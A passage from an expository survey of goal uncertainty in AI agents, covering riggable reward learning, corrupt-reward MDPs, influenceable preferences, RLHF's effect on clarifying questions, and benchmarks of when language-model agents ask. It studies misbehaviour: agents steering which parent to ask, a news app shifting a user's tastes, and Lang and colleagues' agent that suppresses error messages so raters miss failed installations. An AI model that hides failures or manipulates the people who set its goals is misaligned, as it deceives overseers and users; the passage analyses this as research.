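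As a remedy, Armstrong and colleagues propose that the agent learn what the evidence would have shown if it had followed some fixed default policy. They compare this to telling an agent to maximise the reward function that people would have written down and put in an envelope if they had never turned the agent on. The agent could put its own message in the envelope, but it would learn nothing from this about what people would have written.

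The idea was tested in a grid world containing the two parents, money worth 10 for a banker, and a stethoscope worth 1 for a doctor. Each step has a penalty of 0.1. The default policy is to walk straight to the mother, so her answer counts as correct.

| What the parents would say | What the ordinary agent does | Its true reward | Reward with the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
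| Both "doctor" | Takes the money without asking | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father, who is nearer | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| They agree, either answer equally likely | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 |

The agents know these probabilities from training. In the first row, the ordinary agent already knows what the mother will say but has to visit her for the answer to count. In the second row, it avoids asking her because it would then have to become a doctor. While it remains undecided, its learning rule gives it half the banker's reward for taking the money.

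The remedy requires designers to define terms such as "asking" and "parent" precisely in advance. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that a learning process that people can modify while it runs is almost certain to be riggable. Making the process uninfluenceable would remove the incentive to manipulate those people, but could make a mistake in its definition permanent, as in the problem of fully updated deference.

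### Corrupted rewards

An agent can receive false evidence without trying to manipulate anything. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a household robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower, so that it observes the maximum reward there. A corrupt reward MDP models rewards that may be wrong, rather than missing as in monitored MDPs. It adds a corruption function C to an ordinary MDP, so that in state s the agent observes r̂ = C_s(r) instead of the true reward r.

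If any corruption is possible, the agent can't tell whether the shower is excellent or its sensor is broken, and the theorem about half the largest possible loss applies. Knowing that corruption is rare may not help much. Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent can do almost as badly as possible even when at most two states are corrupt, it can move freely, and high rewards are common. This holds even if the agent maximises its expected true reward and uses observed rewards only as evidence. With 100 states that might be corrupt and rewards between 0 and 1, its worst-case average loss approaches 0.99 per step.

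The agent can observe the shower's reward only while standing in the shower, so nothing contradicts the false reading. Everitt and colleagues therefore recommend decoupled feedback, which lets the agent learn about one state while it is in a different one. Suppose there are two states, each worth 0 or 1, and the agent knows that at most one is corrupt.

| Type of feedback | What the agent observes | True rewards still possible (state 1, state 2) |
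|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | In state 1, that it is worth 0; in state 2, that it is worth 1 | (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) |
| Decoupled | In both states, that state 1 is worth 0 and state 2 is worth 1 | (0, 1) |

With decoupled feedback, any other pair of rewards would mean that both states' reports were false. More generally, when at most q states are corrupt, the agent can learn all the true rewards if it can observe each one either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2q different states. In the latter case, correct reports always outnumber false ones.

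Assistance games offer some decoupling, because a principal's action is evidence about the states it could lead to. But the guarantee assumes that false reports depend on where the agent is, as they do with a faulty sensor. A principal with the same mistaken belief everywhere would give consistent but false evidence, which a majority vote wouldn't correct.

### When the principal's preferences change

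All of these remedies assume that there is a fixed goal to find. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) drops this assumption by defining a dynamic reward MDP, ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩, in which the principal's reward parameter θ can change over time and the agent's actions can influence it. Different values of θ can give the same event different rewards, so the designer has to decide which of the principal's preferences count.

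Suppose a news app can show its user either long articles or short clips for ten days. The user initially values a day of articles at 5 and a day of clips at 2. After two days of clips, they value articles at 1 and clips at 8.

| Preferences used to score each day | Articles only | Clips only |
|---|---|---|
| The user's original preferences | 50 | 20 |
| The user's preferences on that day | 50 | 68 |
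| The user's preferences at the end | 50 | 80 |

An agent that scores each day by the user's preferences at the time will show clips to change those preferences. It could do this even if it always knew exactly what the user wanted, so better inference wouldn't solve the problem. Scoring every day by the user's original preferences removes the incentive, but it would also penalize a music teacher whose student came to enjoy difficult pieces.

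According to the 2024 paper, existing alignment techniques may systematically encourage questionable influence when preferences can change. Its formal model is meant as a first step towards methods that account for this, but it doesn't settle which preference changes are legitimate.

### Whether there is a true utility function

A more basic objection is that people may not have a single utility function even at one moment. *The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) bases this objection on the political philosopher Isaiah Berlin's argument that values such as liberty, equality and mercy often have no common measure. A utility function assigns a number to every outcome, so for any two outcomes, either one is better or they are equally good.

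Some choices don't seem to fit this pattern. Someone may be unable to rank a career in law against one in music. If the two were exactly equal, a slightly higher salary in law would settle the choice, but often it doesn't. On Berlin's view, there are no correct weights for the person to find.

An assistance game can represent uncertainty about which utility function the principal has, but not about whether they have one. Spizzirri adds that records of people's choices can't by themselves establish what an AI ought to do. Armstrong and Mindermann similarly compare their result to David Hume's claim that facts alone never imply what ought to be.

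Designers could keep several objectives separate and rule out only plans that are worse than another in every respect. Spizzirri calls this an improvement but argues that it postpones the problem. A system that moderates online discussion still has to remove a post or leave it up. It must weigh free expression against safety, choose arbitrarily, or ask a person, which it can't do for every post.

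A model can be useful without being literally true. People who want a particular folder or are building a house from a plan have preferences definite enough for a utility function to describe them well, and experiments have shown that agents using such models can help them. Spizzirri accepts that fixed objectives are often adequate for limited tools that people monitor, and that representing uncertainty explicitly makes assistance games better than methods that don't. Spizzirri objects mainly to relying on a fixed model for capable, autonomous systems that change the world in which people formed their preferences.

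Even with a useful model, an agent can mistake a conflict between values for missing information. Suppose a moderator gives a different answer each time the agent asks how much free expression matters compared with safety. An agent using a Boltzmann model would treat the differences as random mistakes around a true weight and grow more confident in the average with every answer. It would then stop asking and apply that weight to new posts, including the kind the moderator had never been able to decide on.

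## Goal uncertainty in language-model agents

An agent that plans with a POMDP stores its belief about the goal as explicit probabilities, but language-model agents usually do not. The model reads the conversation so far and writes the next piece of text, and the software around it turns some of that text into actions, such as running a command or clicking a button. The model receives no prior over candidate goals, and no step applies Bayes' rule to update one. It might still learn to act as if it had a belief about the goal, since predicting what people write often requires guessing what they want. Whether it does depends partly on what its training rewards.

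### Ratings of single replies

Many developers train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare alternative replies to the same conversation, and the language model learns to write replies that score highly with a reward model trained on their choices.

A clarifying question scores poorly under this arrangement because its benefit comes later. In the drinks example, asking first was worth 9, with −1 for the question and 10 for the drink that followed. A rater who scores only the first reply counts only the −1. Making tea immediately is worth 2 on average, so the agent learns to guess.

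Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that this is why language models so often assume one meaning of an ambiguous request. In their alternative, simulated users answer each clarifying question and then judge the model's final answer. Ties go to the direct answer, which discourages needless questions. After this training, the answers of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters matched the users' intended meanings 4–5% better than after standard training.

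*STaR-GATE* (2024) cites earlier evidence that models ask fewer follow-up questions after RLHF. Laidlaw and colleagues add that RLHF also discourages hedging, which is one of their reasons for proposing assistance games as a replacement. The problem comes from when people give ratings, though, so developers could also reduce it by having people rate whole conversations or finished tasks.

### Raters who see only part of the work

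Rating finished tasks creates another problem if the raters can't see everything the agent did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) describes an agent that installs graphics drivers and then tries to install CUDA. The rater sees only a log, and the agent can add a short instruction that suppresses error messages, so the log doesn't show that an installation failed.

Not attempting the installation is worth 0, a failure with a visible error is worth −5, and a hidden failure is worth −5 − r, where r is an extra penalty for hiding it. When the log contains nothing about CUDA, the rater assigns probability p to the agent having hidden a failure and 1 − p to it never having tried. The table shows the values for r = 1 and p = 0.5.

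| What the agent did | What the log shows | True value | Value the rater expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tried and failed | An error | −5 | −5 |
| Tried, failed and hid the error | Nothing | −6 | −3 |
| Did not try | Nothing | 0 | −3 |

A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so only failures affect the comparison. The rater prefers a silent log to a visible error when p(5 + r) is less than 5, where p is the rater's probability that a silent log means a hidden failure. For r = 1, training therefore rewards hiding errors unless p is more than 83%.

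A very suspicious rater causes the opposite problem. At p = 0.9, a silent log has an expected value of −5.4, which is worse than a visible failure. If the installation rarely works, the agent should stop after installing the drivers. But stopping also leaves a silent log, which the rater scores below a visible error, so the agent learns to attempt an installation that will probably fail.

Lang and colleagues describe two kinds of behaviour. In deceptive inflation, the agent looks better by making the rater overestimate its work more. In overjustification, the agent gives up true reward to stop the rater underestimating its work. They prove that if each state always produces the same observation, a suboptimal policy that RLHF favours over a truly optimal one must show at least one of these behaviours.

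Lang and colleagues assume that the rater doesn't know the agent's policy. A rater who knew the policy exactly and reasoned perfectly would score it correctly on average, even without seeing anything. The principal in Emmons and colleagues' version of the CUDA task is close to this position, and the best agent there turned on logging and revealed its failures. That agent was also maximising the true reward, whereas RLHF trains an agent to maximise the reward that raters think they see.

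A reward model could instead account for what the rater believes about the hidden events. This led to the best policy in three of four small simulations, while standard RLHF never found it. Lang and colleagues attribute one of the three successes to luck, because the feedback didn't fully determine the reward. In the CUDA example, the rater can't tell a success with suppressed error messages from an ordinary success, so a reward function that greatly overvalues suppression can fit the ratings perfectly.

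### Candidate goals written in natural language

Some researchers add the missing belief to a language-model agent. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) accounts for the way users refine their goals as they talk. Someone may ask for cake ingredients, then specify a vanilla cake for 12 people, then add that it must contain no dairy. An ordinary assistance game has a single fixed θ from a known set. The paper's open-universe assistance game replaces θ with a set of goals {θₜⁱ} that can grow, shrink and change at each step t, and the reward is the number of active goals the agent has satisfied.

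Exact planning is intractable here, so their method, GOOD, uses language models for each part of the job. After each round of dialogue, a model proposes candidate sets of goals in plain English and removes those that no longer fit. In one version, a model then simply picks the likeliest set. In the other, it compares pairs of sets and says which is more likely given the conversation. A set gets two points for each win or loss, and one point for a tie, which counts as a win if both sets seem likely and as a loss if neither does. Its score is

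(win points + 1) / (win points + loss points + 2)

The agent treats a set as reliable enough to act on if this score is at least 0.85 and its estimated variance is at most 0.02. Three wins and no losses give 7/8, or 0.875, which is enough. After one loss, a set needs eight wins.

This score ranks the candidates but is not the probability that a candidate is right. Suppose four candidate sets have probabilities of 28%, 24%, 24% and 24%, and the model always picks the more likely of any two. The first set wins all three of its comparisons and passes the threshold, although it is probably wrong. An agent that computed expected rewards from the actual probabilities might well ask a question instead.

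Ma and colleagues tested the ranking step on 30 multiple-choice questions, using four rewordings of each of the five answers as candidate goals. Pairwise comparison ranked a correct candidate first every time. Asking GPT-5.4-mini or GPT-4.1-mini directly for the most likely candidate, or for a probability distribution, succeeded 56–63% of the time. But ranking can only find the right goal if it is on the list, and when a model had to generate the candidates itself, pairwise comparison succeeded only 33% of the time, compared with 37% for a model that just answered the question.

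A further evaluation tested the full GOOD system on grocery shopping, household robotics and coding, with simulated users. One baseline planned from the full conversation and another from a summary. In every domain, at least one configuration of GOOD matched or beat both baselines on task performance, at a somewhat higher price per round. This comparison favours GOOD, which had seven configurations across its two versions, while the baselines used a single model setting. GOOD also scored much higher on interpretability, but the scoring rules explicitly penalised systems that didn't display their reasoning about goals.

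### User rules about the agent's belief

Bramblett and Srivastava (2024), in *Belief-State Query Policies for Planning With Preferences Under Partial Observability*, let users state rules that refer to the agent's belief. Their planner is a conventional POMDP program, not a language model. In their example, a robot loses contact with its spaceship and doesn't know which of the two is broken. The user would rather risk an unnecessary repair to the robot than to the ship, so the rules are:

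- if P(robot broken) > Θ₁, repair the robot;
- otherwise, if P(ship broken) > Θ₂, repair the ship;
- otherwise, wait.

The user decides the order of the rules, and the planner chooses the thresholds Θ₁ and Θ₂ that fix the fault soonest on average. Infinitely many thresholds are possible, but Bramblett and Srivastava prove that the planner needs to check only finitely many choices when the task has a time limit. In a limited number of steps, the robot can receive only finitely many sequences of observations, so it can hold only finitely many beliefs. Changing a threshold affects the robot's behaviour only if the threshold crosses one of those beliefs. In the tiger problem, for example, the belief that the tiger is on the left can be 0.85 or 0.97 but nothing in between, so thresholds of 0.86 and 0.96 produce the same behaviour.

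The planner considers only policies that follow the user's rules, and its search converges on the fastest one. This guarantees compliance with the rules as written, which may not be what the user meant. In this example, the user wants the robot to repair itself if there is a "high" probability that it is broken. With a limit of 12 steps, one of the locally best solutions sets Θ₁, the threshold for "high", at 0.16 or lower, and the robot heads for its own repair station whatever it observes. A user who thinks of "high" as 90% would have to fix the threshold in advance. The guarantee also depends on an accurate belief, since a robot with a faulty sensor model could follow every rule and still repair the wrong thing.

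The same kind of rule could apply to goals. A user might require an agent to ask before deleting anything unless it is at least 95% sure the user wants the deletion. A language-model agent could follow such a rule only if it had a meaningful probability to compare with the threshold.

### How often agents ask, and whether it helps

*PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao et al., 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, as web-browsing agents. A language model played users of different ages and backgrounds, who rephrased 74 tasks in their own words and often left out details. The agents could ask up to five questions per task, but they asked only 609 in 3,330 runs, or about one for every five runs. Only 24% of these questions were about a requirement the user had omitted.

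The average share of requirements met fell from 69% with the original instructions to 44% with the users' versions. For GPT-6 Astra, it fell from 68% to 43%. When Li and colleagues forced GPT-6 Astra to ask at least one question before acting, the share was 42%, so asking more did not help.

One reason is that missing information caused only a minority of the failures. In 60% of the cases where an agent did worse with the user's version, it had acted on what the user said but got something wrong. In 17%, the only requirements it missed were ones the user had never mentioned. In another 11%, the agent stopped because the user had asked for a draft or a chance to review the work, which the scoring program counted as a failure. The program always scored the result against the original instruction, so it also penalised agents for following new wishes that their questions brought out.

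Missing information has a larger effect when researchers remove it deliberately. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro, on 48 computer tasks, parts of which had been removed or made ambiguous. Each model ran with each of four harnesses, the software that manages a model's context and tools. A run succeeded if the agent finished the intended task and respected all its constraints.

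In these experiments, Huang and colleagues estimated the benefit of answering the agents' questions without actually answering them. They replaced the result of each run that included a question with the same system's average result on the full instructions.

| Problem with the instructions | Success observed | Estimated success if users answered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.5% | – |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.0% | 31.6% |
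| Goal missing | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context ambiguous | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Context missing | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 33.7% | 36.8% |
| Constraints missing | 0.0% | 3.2% |

These estimates are optimistic, because they assume one question would recover everything missing from the instructions. Even so, questions would have helped least where the constraints were ambiguous or missing. With missing constraints, agents completed 77.5% of the tasks but broke at least one unstated rule in each one. A missing goal is obvious because the agent doesn't know what to produce, but a task with a missing constraint looks complete, so the agent has no particular reason to ask. This resembles Yudkowsky's objection to the off-switch argument, that uncertainty makes an agent defer only on questions it regards as open.

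*One More Turn, Less Regret* (Ta, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing language models as planners under goal uncertainty. Its benchmark gives each ambiguous question a hidden intended meaning. A model scores 1 for identifying that meaning, with deductions for the text it writes and for asking unhelpful questions. The paper compares this score with that of a planner that works directly with the list of possible meanings. A normalised regret of 0 means the model did as well as this planner, and 1 means it did no better than the best immediate answer.

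| Model | Intended meaning found | Average questioning turns | Normalised regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84% | 1.4 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4.1 | 79% | 1.2 | 0.58 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 77% | 1.2 | 0.77 |
| K2-Think V2 | 74% | 4.1 | 8.75 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro got just under half of the possible gain from asking questions. K2-Think V2 found the right meaning almost as often as GPT-5 Mini, but it wrote so much that it would have done far better by guessing. In a product-search version, the best of three models had a regret of 0.99, so its questions brought almost no net benefit. These models are older than those in *PersonaCUABench*, and simulated users supplied all the answers.

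Models also make different mistakes when asking for clarification. According to *LHAW* (2026), in trials where agents asked questions, GPT-5.2 asked for more clarification than it needed 38% of the time, while Gemini models asked for too little 31% of the time.

Training can improve when agents ask for clarification and what they ask. *Asking What Matters* (2026) describes a model that asks about software tasks, trained to favour relevant questions that users can answer. It matched GPT-5's success rate of about 37% while asking an average of 3.0 questions, compared with GPT-5's 5.1. An agent trained with the *CLEAT* method (2026) asked for clarification on 86% of vague instructions. Across both vague and complete instructions, it correctly decided whether to ask 84% of the time.

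A simple confidence threshold may not be enough to decide when to ask in a longer task. In *Self-Regulation and Requesting Interventions*, Min, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a model to estimate an agent's chance of success at each step, and called in a stronger model or a search procedure whenever the chance was low. The estimate predicted well which tasks would fail. But after each intervention the original agent took over again and soon ran into trouble, so this rule could do worse than asking for help at random steps. Min and colleagues got better results by planning over the later states that help would lead to. The help made up for the agent's limited abilities rather than clarifying its goal, but the value of a clarifying question also depends on what the agent will do with the answer.

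### Whether confidence tracks the right goal

The experiments on asking do not show whether an agent can accurately estimate how likely it is to have understood the user. The nearest evidence comes from *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026), which tests small models on classifying what users want. It measures a model's confidence as the probability the model assigns to its own output, and computes the average gap between confidence and accuracy. The gap was 0.07 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which chose the right intent 62% of the time, and 0.77 for SmolLM2-1.7B-Instruct. Some models' output probabilities therefore contain useful information about a user's intent, at least when the possible intents form a fixed list.

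The confidence that models state in words looks less reliable, although the evidence concerns other kinds of question. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six models guessed the ages of authors. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and GPT-4o reported higher confidence when they were wrong than when they were right. DeepSeek V4's stated confidence barely varied, averaging 88 out of 100 with a standard deviation of 5. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) also finds little difference between models' confidence in correct and incorrect answers, and finds that models are more confident in an answer when it appears as their own than when it appears as the user's.

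If the same pattern holds for goals, an agent's stated confidence would be a poor basis for deciding when to ask. In the drinks example, the agent should ask unless it is more than 95% sure which drink the principal wants. An agent that always reported about 88% would ask almost every time, even after the principal had answered.

### Behaviour and belief

An agent that asks a sensible question may be planning under uncertainty about the goal, or it may have learned to ask questions when a request sounds vague. Either kind of agent would do well on a test that counts questions about vague instructions. Researchers could distinguish them by keeping the request the same and changing the stakes. An agent that plans under uncertainty about the goal should ask more when a mistake would do more harm, ask less when the user's time is more valuable, and stop once no answer could change its action.

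The results so far give only weak evidence that agents hold this kind of belief about the goal. In *AM-Bench*, agents asked questions in 27% of underspecified runs with one harness and 9–11% with the other three, on the same tasks with the same models. A harness can change how easy it seems to ask, so this difference doesn't rule out a belief about the goal, but it shows that something else strongly affects whether agents ask. In *PersonaCUABench*, only a small share of questions concerned omitted requirements, which suggests poor targeting, though an agent might reasonably be unsure about things that the benchmark doesn't score. Unreliable stated confidence doesn't prove that a model lacks a useful internal estimate, since it may report that estimate badly.

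Adding an explicit list of goals makes it easier to test whether an agent's beliefs about the goal affect its actions, but doesn't show that they do. GOOD gives its list to a language model along with the conversation, and the model could choose its action from the conversation alone. Ma and colleagues' interpretability score measures whether a judge can trace each action to the list, which would be possible even if the list had no effect. A stronger test would be to keep the conversation fixed, edit the list, and check whether the action changes. Bramblett and Srivastava's robot would pass such a test because its rules take the belief as their input. If the robot is about to repair itself and someone lowers its estimate of the probability that it is broken below Θ₁, it will repair the ship or wait instead.
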